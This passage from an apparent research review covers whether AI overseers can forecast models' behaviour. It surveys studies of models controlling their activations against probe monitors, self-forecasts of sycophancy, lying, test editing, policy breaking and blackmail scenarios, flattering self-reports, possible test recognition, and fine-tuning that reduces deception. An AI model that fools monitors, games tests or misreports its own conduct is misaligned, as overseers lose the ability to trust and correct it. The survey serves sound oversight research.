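Ji-An and colleagues had earlier reported that models could control their activations. In their experiment, the model received sentences with labels derived from its own activations and then had to produce activations that matched one of the labels. If the examples with that label were morally good sentences, the model could succeed by writing another good sentence. Singh and colleagues found a similar weakness in a related task, where the model had to predict the labels of new sentences. Classifiers given only the input text, before the model had processed it, did as well as the model.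 When Singh and colleagues made the labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the base-rate baseline.

Aoki and colleagues removed this shortcut by making the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, a probe scored the model's activations from 0 to 100, and the model was instructed to make the score as high as possible. For example, the score rose in one condition when the activations looked more positive in sentiment, and in another when they looked more negative. The model could not tell from the text what the score measured, so it would have needed access to its own internal state to succeed.

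The researchers tested four open-weight models on sentiment, morality and truth, at five depths in each model. They also asked the models to classify the sentence, to see whether their answers had shifted. Of 120 statistical tests, 45 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, but all the effects were small. More than half of these (24) came from the sentiment task. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 19 of its 30 tests and the larger Qwen3-32B in only 6, so the ability did not simply grow with size. In one set of sentiment results, the activations became more positive even when the scores were random, which suggests that repetition alone can shift them.

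Success on this task would be evidence of privileged access, but failure is not evidence that models lack it, because the scores were imprecise (the probes' average accuracy was only 73.1%) and finding out what a score measures is hard. The result matters less for forecasting than for monitors that read activations, which a model might try to fool. An overseer can predict what it would do without being able to control its activations.

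### Modelling oneself and being aware of oneself

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey separates two abilities that are easy to confuse in these experiments. The first is knowing facts of the form "if I were in situation X, I would do Y", which he prefers to call self-modelling, self-knowledge or self-simulation. The second is access to one's own current internal states, for which he would reserve the word "introspection".

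He sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's description of its state must be accurate, and it must depend on that state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. The state must influence the description internally, not through text the model has already written. Finally, the model must represent that it is in that state, not merely put the state into words. For example, if an experimenter stimulates a model so that it is inclined to say "love", and it completes the sentence "I am thinking about" with that word, the model may not have noticed anything before it produced the word.

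Gemini's temperature report fails the third condition because Gemini judged its temperature from a sentence it had written. Lindsey designed his own experiments, in which he inserted concepts into Claude's activations, to meet the first three conditions and give indirect evidence for the fourth. Even with a favorable setup, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the inserted concept only about 20% of the time.

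An overseer could fail all of these tests and still forecast well, because self-simulation requires only self-modelling. Conversely, a model might detect an unusual pattern in its activations but be unable to predict whether it would edit a failing test.

### Predicting a close relative

If accuracy depends on similarity, an overseer can predict a close relative without any knowledge of itself, by responding to the situation and assuming that the relative would respond the same way. But its accuracy should fall as the target becomes less like it. By the projection formula, an overseer that predicts itself correctly 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions would be right 86% of the time about a target that agrees with it on 95% of questions. Its accuracy would drop to 74% at 80% agreement and to 58% at 60% agreement, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

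Privileged access would do little to slow this decline, because the most private knowledge is the least likely to apply to another model. The results of Ashuach and colleagues illustrate the problem. An overseer that can tell it will fail to recall an obscure fact learns little about the memory of a target trained on different data. Its sense that a mathematical problem is hard is more likely to be true for the target too. When the target's measured history is available, even the target's own privileged access may add little. In one of Blandfort and Pawar's tests, an outside model predicted a target better than the target predicted itself when both used that history.

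Overall similarity can also mislead, as in the earlier example of an overseer and a copy trained to edit tests. In the grammar experiment, the match between versions of a model before and after instruction training was about as good as the match within a single model. There is little reason to expect instruction training to change a model's grammar, but it is meant to change how the model responds to requests.

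Related models learn from much the same text, so they may share both behaviour and a theory of how AI systems behave. An overseer could therefore predict a related model accurately by simulating itself or by applying that theory. A researcher could test which it does by fine-tuning the overseer to behave differently while leaving the related model unchanged. If the overseer's forecasts shifted towards its own new behaviour, that would suggest self-simulation. If they stayed the same, the overseer was probably relying on a theory. The test would work only if the fine-tuning did not also change the overseer's theory of how other models behave.

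## Are a model's forecasts about itself or about AI assistants in general?

Even models from different companies may share a theory of how AI assistants behave. A model's forecast of its own behavior could therefore be true of most assistants and contain nothing specific to that model. Blandfort and Pawar tested this in *Strangers to Themselves* by asking models about themselves and then asking them the same questions about AI agents in general.

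### Forecasting a rate

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers asked a model about its response to a single prompt. Blandfort and Pawar asked about a model's dispositions, meaning how often it would do something across many situations. In their sycophancy evaluation, a model answers 20 multiple-choice exam questions in each of 57 subjects. After each answer, the user insists that a different option is right. The model's rate for a subject is the share of its initially correct answers that it then abandons. In a separate session, the researchers describe this situation and ask the model how many times out of 100 it would change its answer.

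The main score is the correlation between forecast and actual rates across subjects. Suppose a model abandons 10% of its correct answers in history, 40% in law and 70% in physics. Forecasts of 0%, 5% and 10% would score a perfect 1 despite being far too low. A forecast of 40% for every subject would score 0 because it does not distinguish between subjects. Llama 3.3 70B made this kind of uniform forecast, giving 0% for every subject.

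Eight other evaluations work similarly. They test, for example, whether a model favours some demographic groups in loan and parole decisions, lies under pressure, or picks an exam answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns more points. In another, the model works as an airline's agent, and a customer pushes it to break the airline's policy. The study has twelve model entries from six companies. Six are small and medium-sized models, and the other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered once with reasoning off and once with reasoning on a low setting.

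Twenty questions give only a rough estimate of a model's true rate, so even a perfect forecaster would not reach a correlation of 1. The researchers therefore estimated a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that the measurements allow:

ceiling = √reliability

Reliability means how closely two repeats of the same measurement would agree. If reliability is 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8. The researchers left out cases with a reliability below 0.5, where a low score could reflect poor measurement instead of poor self-knowledge.

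They compared fifteen forecasting methods, using one part of the data to choose each method's wording and settings. They then wrote down thirteen expected results before scoring the remaining data, the frozen test set, once. Nine expectations held, one held partly and three failed.

### Who the question is about

The table shows the average correlation with the target's actual rates. For the last column, the researchers averaged the other models' answers about themselves and used the result to predict the target.

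| Information given | Target about itself | Target about "capable AI agents in general" | Other models about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Target's measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 | – | – |
| Exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

When the models were given only a description, their forecasts about themselves were almost useless. Seeing their own record helped, and seeing the exact test items helped a little more. In the sycophancy evaluation, providing the test items meant showing the model each exam question with the user's objection, asking for a forecast, and averaging the forecasts for each subject. Even then, the correlation was +0.24, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the rates.

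Asking about AI agents in general worked at least as well as asking about "you" with the same items. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that asking about "you" helped. The +0.35 for other models' answers is harder to interpret, because averaging several models' answers cancels out some of the random error in each.

A model's own record was no more useful to it than to an outsider. Claude Sonnet 4, which was not one of the targets, read each target's record and predicted the target's other rates at +0.28, compared with +0.19 for the target itself. Sonnet 4 may be a better forecaster, so the researchers also had six models read one another's records. On average, a model predicted itself from its own record (+0.24) no better than it predicted another model from that model's record (+0.25). *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also found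 that an outside model trained on a target's record predicted the target as well as the target did after the same training.

The best predictor of a target was the average measured behaviour of the other models, at +0.53. Blandfort and Pawar do not expect self-forecasts to beat this figure. They use it to estimate how much of a target's behaviour is specific to it:

specific share = 1 − (*r*/*c*)²

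Here *r* is the correlation between the target's rates and the other models' average, and *c* is the noise ceiling. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.8, the specific share is about 0.44. The estimated share was about 0.04 for exam accuracy and about 0.97 for breaking airline policy. The exam share is small because models largely do badly on the same subjects. A model that shows no special knowledge of its own exam accuracy has therefore missed very little.

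### Whose behaviour the answers fit

If models forecast by simulating themselves, each model's forecasts should fit its own behaviour best. Blandfort and Pawar took models' forecasts about themselves, made from the exact items, and compared them with every model's behaviour. The forecasts correlated at +0.27 with the forecasting model's own behaviour and at +0.25 with other models' behaviour.

Self-simulation would also produce some fit with other models, because models behave alike to some extent. If a forecast were the model's own behaviour plus random error, its correlation with another model's behaviour would be 0.27 times the correlation between the two models' behaviour. After allowing for measurement noise, the average behaviour of the other models typically correlated with a target's at about 0.69, and a single other model would usually correlate less. Self-simulation should therefore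 give a correlation below about 0.19, rather than the observed 0.25. The evaluations differ too much for this estimate to be precise, but the forecasts seem to fit other models better than they would under self-simulation.

Another test compared a model's forecasts for itself with its forecasts for agents in general. If asking about "you" draws on self-knowledge, the model should forecast a higher rate for itself than for agents in general in situations where it actually misbehaves more than other models. In four versions of this test, the correlation between the forecast difference and the actual difference ranged from −0.03 to +0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

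Both results fit theory-based prediction if models from different companies use much the same theory. They could have learned it from text about AI assistants in their training data. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that the assistant is one of many characters a model can produce. If so, a model asked about itself might describe the character as it appears in that text, including traits that its own version of the character does not have.

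In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in everyday work, such as giving advice or planning a trip. They observed 14 models on 86 tasks and recorded 23 aspects of the models' behaviour, including when the models asked the user questions and whether they searched the web. They then gave each model a multiple-choice questionnaire about what it typically did. Its answers matched its own most common behaviour 50.9% of the time and other models' 48.7% of the time. Random choices would have matched 33.3%.

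Claude Opus 5 was an exception. Its forecasts matched its own behaviour on 13 of 23 questions (56.5%) and the average other model's on about 7 (31.8%). If it had just been repeating the usual description of an assistant, its forecasts would have fitted the other models better. This is a sign of real self-knowledge, but 23 questions is a small sample. It is also the most extreme result among 14 models, and some of the others described their peers better than themselves.

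### Could models still be simulating themselves?

Equal accuracy on the two questions would not rule out self-simulation if models also simulated themselves when asked about agents in general. One of Blandfort and Pawar's experiments suggests that this can happen. Models saw exam questions and predicted how well a named model would do on them. Their predictions fitted their own accuracy (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). Just reading a question may have led a model to start working out the answer, and how hard it found the question may then have influenced its forecast for the named model.

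That would be self-simulation followed by projection. However, this result comes from the data used to develop the methods. In that data, models' forecasts about themselves also fit their own exam accuracy clearly better than they fit other models' accuracy, but this advantage almost disappeared on the frozen test set (+0.43 for their own accuracy and +0.40 for other models').

The researchers also rewrote the instructions in the third person, in case the word "you" was prompting models to simulate themselves in both versions. With the exact items, accuracy stayed between +0.32 and +0.38 whatever the wording, and the researchers conclude that models were not simulating themselves when they gave the generic answers. The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the test items were unchanged and a model can start answering a question even when the instructions don't address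 it as "you". The comparison of +0.27 with +0.25 is better evidence against self-simulation, because simulated answers should reflect the model's own quirks under any wording.

Forecasts from the exact items also contained a little information that the other models' average behaviour did not. After the researchers statistically removed that average, a correlation of +0.12 remained, mostly from the sycophancy and demographic-bias evaluations. This correlation could reflect self-knowledge, or a general understanding of the items that this group's average behaviour happened not to reflect. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* argues that accuracy alone often cannot settle such questions, and proposes looking inside the model for computation that it uses both to make a decision and to report it.

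Even accurate self-simulation would not help much if the model simulated the wrong situation. Blandfort and Pawar had another model write scenarios from each description, then ran the target on them and used its behaviour as the forecast. The correlation was only +0.14, even though the target itself was being run. The method did much better (+0.56) on a set of scenarios in which an agent can blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die. When the scenario writer was also given the original material, the correlation on that set fell to +0.27. Its new scenarios copied the format of an email inbox but rarely recreated the pressure that had led models to misbehave. An overseer with only a vague description of the target's situation would face the same problem, however accurately it could simulate itself.

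### The flattering shift

Asking models about "you" rather than about agents in general made their forecasts more favourable but no more specific to the model. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, models predicted lower rates for themselves than for agents in general, by 15 percentage points when working from a description and 9 when given the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves, by 7 points from a description and 2 with the exact items.

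Models' forecasts about themselves can be more flattering than their forecasts about agents in general and still be more accurate. When models had only a description of the test that rewards wrong exam answers, the rates they forecast for themselves were on average 2 points too low, while those they forecast for agents in general were 31 points too high. Across all nine evaluations, asking about agents in general reduced the average understatement from 19 points to 7 but didn't make individual forecasts more accurate. The average size of the errors, ignoring their direction, was 25 points when the question asked about "you" and 27 when it asked about agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar call this analysis descriptive because they compared the levels of the two answers only after seeing the test results.

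Models also seem to answer the question about "you" with a policy ("I would not") and the question about agents in general with an estimate of frequency. Across the six smaller models, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly 0, compared with 49% of the answers about agents in general. Describing the misbehaviour more explicitly could make the denial stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast of how often it would choose the higher-scoring wrong answer fell from 75% to 0% once the researchers spelled out what the test measured. An overseer should take little reassurance from a model's forecast that it would not misbehave.

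Models' descriptions of themselves can be flattering or unflattering. In the *AgentHabit* questionnaire, 96.4% of answers said that the model openly admits its mistakes, though it did so in only 22.9% of the relevant cases. But the models also commonly said that they did not visibly check their results. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) found that models often reported more impulsiveness under strong emotion than they showed in concrete scenarios. The shift also seems to depend on the task, since *Self Attribution Bias When AI Monitors Go Easy on Themselves* reports that telling a model an action is its own barely changes how it grades that action.

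Some models do seem to know how harmful they are overall. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) compared 15 models, including some that fine-tuning had made harmful and some that had then been trained further to correct this. The models' ratings of their own harmfulness correlated with the harmful intentions they expressed (0.89), and those intentions correlated with their measured harmfulness (0.90). This is compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's results, because a model could know that it has become more harmful without knowing in which situations it will cause harm.

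### Larger models

The largest models were not detectably better at describing themselves. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, their forecasts from a description were 0.02 better than those of the smaller models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17. When given the exact items, the larger models scored +0.36 and the smaller ones +0.32, but the larger models' answers fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. Any improvement in the larger models seems to come from better judging how assistants in general would respond.

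The interval is wide enough to include a modest gain in self-knowledge. Across the twelve entries, models that scored higher on the exam questions tended to forecast themselves better from a description (correlation +0.48), although a pattern this strong would arise by chance about 12% of the time. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 are no longer their makers' strongest models, and Opus 5's result in *AgentHabit* is a reason to test newer ones.

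### One answer and many situations

These results can be reconciled with those of Binder and colleagues, whose fine-tuned models learned to predict features of their own short answers. A model can compute a short answer while producing its forecast, but it cannot do the same for a rate. To find out by simulation how often it gives way when a user objects to its physics answers, it would have to answer many physics questions, respond to an objection each time and count the results. To give the rate directly, it would need stored knowledge of its own tendencies, and Blandfort and Pawar point out that ordinary training does not reward a model for acquiring that knowledge.

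This explains why forecasts from a description failed, but not why forecasts from the exact items were weak. With the items, the model had to forecast only one response at a time, and the researchers did the averaging. In the sycophancy evaluation, each response was a choice between a few options, which should be easy to simulate. Yet the fine-tuning that greatly improved predictions about single answers made little consistent difference to forecasts from the items. Llama's correlation rose from +0.45 to +0.50, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from +0.40 to +0.33.

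Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the remaining obstacle is chance variation between runs. A model may be able to predict its most likely response but not whether it would give that response 60% or 95% of the time. They did not test this explanation. Alternatively, the training may have taught models to simulate themselves only when a question resembled the training examples, so they did not use the skill when asked about sycophancy or misconduct.

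### Teaching a model its own record

A developer could instead train a model directly on its measured rates. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models, using yes-or-no questions about many kinds of behaviour. They measured each model's tendency to answer yes regardless of what a question asked, and fine-tuned the model to state its own rates of answering yes. All four became much better at predicting this tendency on kinds of question left out of training.

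But the fine-tuning also changed the behaviour that the models had learned to describe. Gemma's tendency to say yes changed by only about 5 percentage points on average, while Llama's changed by about 27. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's forecasts correlated at 0.95 with its old behaviour and at 0.85 with its new behaviour, so they partly described how it behaved before training. Measuring the new behaviour and training again might bring the forecasts and the behaviour closer together, but each round could change the behaviour again.

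Training can also improve a model's forecasts by making the model more typical. After training, Llama's forecasts of its demographic bias improved by 0.22, but the other models' average behaviour also became a better predictor of Llama, by 0.13. Llama's self-knowledge cannot explain that second improvement, because the prediction uses only the other models' behaviour. The remaining 0.09 is a better estimate of what Llama learned about itself. Gains of this kind appeared on some evaluations and not others, and none of the training methods produced a broad improvement.

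### Long tasks and recognisable tests

The evidence is strongest for the five evaluations with short exchanges, where the exact items fully defined the situation. In the four agentic evaluations, the model saw only the start of a task that could run for many steps. A poor forecast there might reflect the model's ignorance of itself or the difficulty of foreseeing what users and tools would do. These evaluations also had few data points, with only seven test conditions for breaking airline policy. The study is therefore least informative about that behaviour, even though its estimated specific share is the largest and a model may have the most to know about itself there.

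Blandfort and Pawar also could not fully determine whether models were unaware of their own behaviour or concealing it. They tried a technique from surveys on sensitive topics, in which the model says only how many items on a list apply to it, so that it never has to admit to a particular one. The technique revealed no hidden self-knowledge. Informal wording that treated misbehaviour as normal produced useful admissions from one model, but not from the others.

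Models that recognise a test create a further problem. Neither Claude Sonnet 5 nor GPT-5.5 took the harmful action in any of the 24 versions of the scenarios involving blackmail, leaks and deaths, each run 20 times. They may be disposed to behave well in such situations, or they may have noticed that the situations were artificial. The researchers had to leave these cases out because a forecaster can't rank versions whose rates are all zero. A model that correctly said it would never blackmail anyone would therefore get no credit.

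## Do language models project themselves onto others?

Even if a model describes AI assistants in general when asked about itself, it may still use its own behaviour to predict another model. Testing this requires a target model that behaves differently from the overseer, because if the two behave alike, a prediction that fits one also fits the other.

### A test for projection

Suppose researchers give the same prompts to an overseer and a target and record what each does. In a separate session, the overseer forecasts the target's behaviour on each prompt. The researchers then fit this equation across the prompts:

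forecast = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × own + *b*₂ × target + *b*₃ × most models

If the question is whether the target will edit failing tests, "own" is 1 when the overseer edited them and 0 when it did not. "Target" records the same for the target, and "most models" is 1 when most other models edited them. A positive *b*₁ indicates projection, because it means the overseer's forecasts follow its own behaviour even after controlling for what the target and other models do.

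The table gives invented average forecasts for situations in which most models leave the tests alone.

| Overseer edits the tests | Target edits the tests | Overseer's forecast for the target |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% |
| Yes | No | 40% |
| No | Yes | 20% |
| Yes | Yes | 50% |

The overseer's forecast rises by 30 percentage points when the overseer would edit the tests and by only 10 when the target does, so *b*₁ is 0.3 and *b*₂ is 0.1. The projection is clearest when the two models differ. The overseer gives the target a 40% chance of editing the tests when only the overseer would edit them, and a 20% chance when only the target does.

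The equation needs the term for most models because an overseer's forecasts can correlate with its own behaviour even when they aren't based on it. Suppose an overseer forecasts 80% when most models edit the tests and 20% when most do not, regardless of what it would do itself, and both situations are equally common. If it acts like the majority 90% of the time, its forecasts will average 74% where it edits the tests and 26% where it does not. Without the term for most models, that 48-point gap would look like strong projection.

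Language models have a lot in common. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to pick words, and "oak" made up 95% of the answers in one category. Even models that avoided the most popular answer tended to agree on the next one. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) found that the pooled judgement of many models was nearly always better than a model's own judgement at predicting whether that model would answer correctly.

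A different bias can appear if the overseer sees the target's earlier answers. According to *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), model judges often predicted that a target would repeat its previous answer. Researchers would have to withhold those answers or account for them in the analysis.

A positive *b*₁ does not show that the projection is a mistake, because the overseer's own behaviour can be evidence about the target's. To test whether the overseer projects too much, researchers could drop the target's behaviour from the right-hand side of the equation, then fit it once to the overseer's forecasts and once to what the target actually did. The second fit estimates how much weight the overseer should give its own behaviour. If that weight is 0.05 and the overseer gives it 0.3, the overseer projects too much. A positive *b*₁ does not prove self-simulation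 either, because the training that gave the overseer an unusual habit could also have taught it that other models share the habit.

No published experiment seems to have run this regression on one language model forecasting another. Blandfort and Pawar came close by collecting exam forecasts, which correlated slightly better with the forecasting model's own performance than with that of the model it was asked about. But those two correlations cannot separate projection from a general sense of which questions are hard. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) has suitable data, because it trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict each other's correct answers as well as their own. When they saw only the questions, the two models were about equally good at predicting Qwen, and about equally good at predicting Llama. If they projected strongly, each should have predicted the other less well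 than the other predicted itself. But each had trained on the record of the model it was predicting, which could have taught it not to project.

### False consensus in language models

In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) gave the four stories from Ross and colleagues' first false-consensus study to four models that are now several generations old. Each model played 40 invented students who differed in name, gender and nationality. When the models could choose freely, they mostly made the same choice for every student, so the researchers didn't have two groups to compare. They instead told the model what the student had chosen and asked what percentage of the public would agree. The table shows how many percentage points higher the model's estimate of an option's popularity was when the student had chosen that option rather than the alternative.

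| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 70B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual or group term papers | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 |
| Appearing in a supermarket advertisement | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 |
| Paying or contesting a traffic ticket | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Voting on space research | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 |

The gaps average about 11 points and are generally smaller than the human students' gaps in 1977. Choi and colleagues report a statistically significant effect in 12 of the 16 cases, including Llama's one-point gap. But significance means less here than it would with people, because one model playing 40 students is not equivalent to 40 independent participants.

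A larger problem is that the assigned choices were not the models' own behaviour. The models' free choices allow a better check, and in the traffic story they are evidence against projection. When GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral could choose, they contested the ticket for all 40 students. Yet all three estimated that most people would pay it, whichever choice the researchers assigned.

The estimates were also sensitive to the prompt. When the researchers added an argument against the student's choice, Claude's gap in the supermarket story went from 25.5 points to −29.5, and Mixtral's from 40.5 to −33.0. A stable tendency to project would not reverse like that. The models may have been giving more weight to whichever option the prompt made prominent.

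The models in Choi and colleagues' experiment may also have been imitating people. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that language models copy human biases from their training data, even when the text labels the behaviour as a bias. The false consensus effect is famous, so a model playing a student in one of the original stories could reproduce it without projecting anything of its own. No later study seems to have repeated the experiment on newer models, or asked models about one another instead of about the public.

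### What the model knows and the character does not

The curse of knowledge is easier to test because researchers can control what a model knows. In a false-belief task, a character misses a change that the reader sees, and the model has to say what the character believes. In one story from Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), a barista fills a jug with oat milk, and a coworker then swaps it for almond milk. Mistral-7B identified the character's belief correctly in 95% of stories when the character saw the change, but its accuracy fell to 33% when the character missed it, which is worse than guessing between the two options. In most of the stories where the character missed the change, the model attributed the reader's knowledge to the character.

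Zhu and colleagues then looked at Mistral's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Many heads held information about what was true, but only a small group in the middle layers held information about what the character believed. Shifting the activations towards the character's view doubled accuracy on the missed-change stories to 66%, but lowered it to 85% on the others. This suggests that Mistral made errors partly because it represented reality much more strongly than the character's belief.

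*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study of 41 open-weight models by Trott and colleagues, which found that sensitivity to what a character knows increased with model size.

Nutchanon Yongsatianchot's study in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), a workshop volume, tested for a subtler version of the bias. In the story, Alice puts her violin in a blue container and goes out. Her sister moves the violin and rearranges the four containers in the room. The model then estimates the percentage chance that Alice will check each container first. Some versions of the story give the violin's new location, while others give only the fact that it is somewhere else. Alice's belief is the same in every version, so the estimates should not change. Human adults in the original 2007 experiment rated the violin's true location 11 points higher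 when they knew it.

Across 1,350 trials, GPT-5 assigned a probability of almost exactly 100% to Alice looking in the blue container, whatever it was told about the violin's location. GPT-4o-mini assigned only 12–35%, apparently because it estimated where the violin might be instead of where Alice would look. GPT-4o assigned 43% when it was not told the true location and about 77% when it was, which is the opposite of a curse of knowledge.

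Yongsatianchot also asked the models to predict how people would answer. GPT-5 expected people to give the blue container 80–85%, but they had given it 59–71%. Its forecast was roughly halfway between their answers and its own, as partial projection would predict. But about half of its written reasoning cited research on similar tasks, typically that 80–90% of people choose the original container. Those figures generally come from simpler tasks with two containers, so GPT-5 may have applied a theory that did not fit this case. GPT-4o-mini made the same mistake in its forecast of people as in its own answers. That also looks like projection, although a model that cannot follow the story would make the same mistake about anyone.

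Passing theory-of-mind tasks may not require much understanding of minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) attributes models' success largely to a general ability to notice when something doesn't match reality, which would work equally well for an outdated photograph. GPT-5's perfect score shows that it can keep its knowledge of the violin's location out of its answer, but not whether it would keep its own habits out of a forecast of another model.

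### Modelling others without modelling oneself

If models predicted others by first consulting themselves, they should find it at least as easy to track their own knowledge as someone else's. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, found that tracking their own knowledge was harder for them. The study tested 28 models and ten people on a text game in which characters enter and leave a room while others move objects between containers. On each turn, the model can tell someone what it knows or ask someone for information, either of which deducts half a point, or it can pass. One character then has to name what is in a particular container, and a correct answer earns that character's team a point.

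The model therefore has to act on what each player knows. If its teammate left before someone switched the objects, it should tell the teammate about the switch. If the model has to answer but left the room while others stayed, its information may be out of date, so it should ask.

When models had to act without written reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any of the tasks. Several newer ones matched people at tracking what others knew. But no model did notably better than chance at recognising its own ignorance, and success on that task did not correlate with success on the others. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on every task.

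This is evidence that models can represent another agent's knowledge without deriving it from a representation of their own knowledge, but it is not conclusive because the tasks differ in another way. The story describes the switch that the teammate misses, whereas in the self-knowledge task the model has to infer that something might have happened after it left. People did well on both tasks despite this difference, but it may have affected the models' performance.

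The models' errors don't look like a curse of knowledge either, because a player who assumed that others shared her knowledge would stay silent too often. Without written reasoning, models instead told teammates things they already knew. Ackerman also tried to make the stories harder. Adding events that changed nobody's knowledge had little effect on accuracy, but adding changes in what a character knew reduced it. This suggests that the successful models were tracking what the character knew.

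A model's ability to recognize what it knows is different from its ability to predict what it would do. A model that fails to notice its ignorance might still use its own inclination to edit a test to predict what another model will do.

### Cooperating with a stranger

Games between models come closer to that case, because a player's best move can depend on whether the other player will choose the same way. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 2 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does. But two exact copies facing the same choice will both cooperate or both defect, and they do better if they cooperate.

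*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in games of this kind. Za and colleagues found that a model's cooperation depended on whether it expected the other player's choices to match its own. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose policy was correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy, although earlier results had suggested that models treat copies of themselves specially.

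Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, explain that the models in that study learned from the prompt whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. The models therefore had no need to assume a similarity, and expecting a matching choice was sound inference. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) puts the condition formally. Let *w*(π, ν) be an agent's prior probability that its own policy is π and its environment, including other agents, is ν. If

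*w*(π, ν) = *w*(π) × *w*(ν)

then the agent treats the two as independent, and its own actions tell it nothing about anyone else. If the prior does not factor in this way, for instance because the agent knows that the other player runs the same program, its own choice is evidence about the other player's. Dawes's student, who treated herself as a random draw from her peers, reasoned from a prior of this second kind.

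Cooperation is an unreliable measure of projection, because a model can expect the other player to make the same choice and still defect. Suppose the other player makes the same choice with probability *s* and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2*s* on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating earns more when *s* is above one half. Evidential decision theory, which values an action by what it indicates about the outcome, supports this calculation. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, so it recommends defecting even against a copy. In one example from Kundu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini, with a stated similarity of 100%, projected completely, reasoning that both players would defect, and then defected.

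Kundu and colleagues varied the stated similarity from 0% to 100% for nine models. As it rose, six of them went from always defecting to always cooperating, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. These models may not assume a stranger is like them, or they may expect the stranger to defect as they do.

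Other results from the same study look less like sound inference. Some models cooperated even when the similarity score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which can't help predict how anyone will play. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised such scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

Five models also estimated similarity themselves. Each read another model's answers and reasoning on a set of questions, without seeing its own answers, and judged how alike the two models were. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the models judged themselves much more alike than their measured agreement showed. This changed how they played. They defected nearly every time and averaged 1.02 points when given similarity scores based on actual agreement, but averaged 1.62 points when using their own estimates.

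The models overestimated how much others resembled them, which is the closest these studies come to showing projection onto other models. They did so possibly because most models write similar-sounding reasoning. Their estimates fell when they saw only the other model's answers. Two models can reason similarly and still reach different wrong answers to a hard question, so a high estimate may be reasonable for style but wrong for behaviour. An overseer that reads a target's chain of thought could make the same mistake and rely too much on its own behaviour to predict the target's.

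That mistake can lead to large errors. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Models from the same developer can also differ widely. The cooperation rate of OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations. A short record of a model's behaviour may be a better guide. Za and colleagues used 5–10 sample scenarios per model to forecast its behaviour in new ones, and explained about half of the variation.

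### Training a model to represent others as itself

Some researchers hope to make models honest by getting them to treat others more as they treat themselves. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, self-other overlap fine-tuning, which draws on research suggesting that empathy depends on the brain representing other people's experiences partly as it represents its own.

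The method uses pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they are about. In one prompt, the model wants to steal an object and has to recommend a room to itself. In the other, a burglar named Bob wants to steal it and the model has to recommend a room to Bob. The researchers run the model on both prompts and record its activations at one chosen layer. They then adjust the model to reduce the average squared difference between the two sets:

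loss = (1/*n*) Σₖ (*A*self,ₖ − *A*other,ₖ)²

Here *A*self,ₖ and *A*other,ₖ are the *k*th of *n* activations on the prompts about the model and about Bob, respectively. The loss has no term for honesty. The idea is that a model has no reason to mislead itself, so if it processes Bob's request as it would its own, it should not mislead Bob.

In the main test, the model wants an expensive object for itself, and Bob asks which room the object is in. If the model sends him to the room with the cheap object, the researchers count that as deception. The table shows how often each model deceived him.

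| Model | Before training | With an instruction to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

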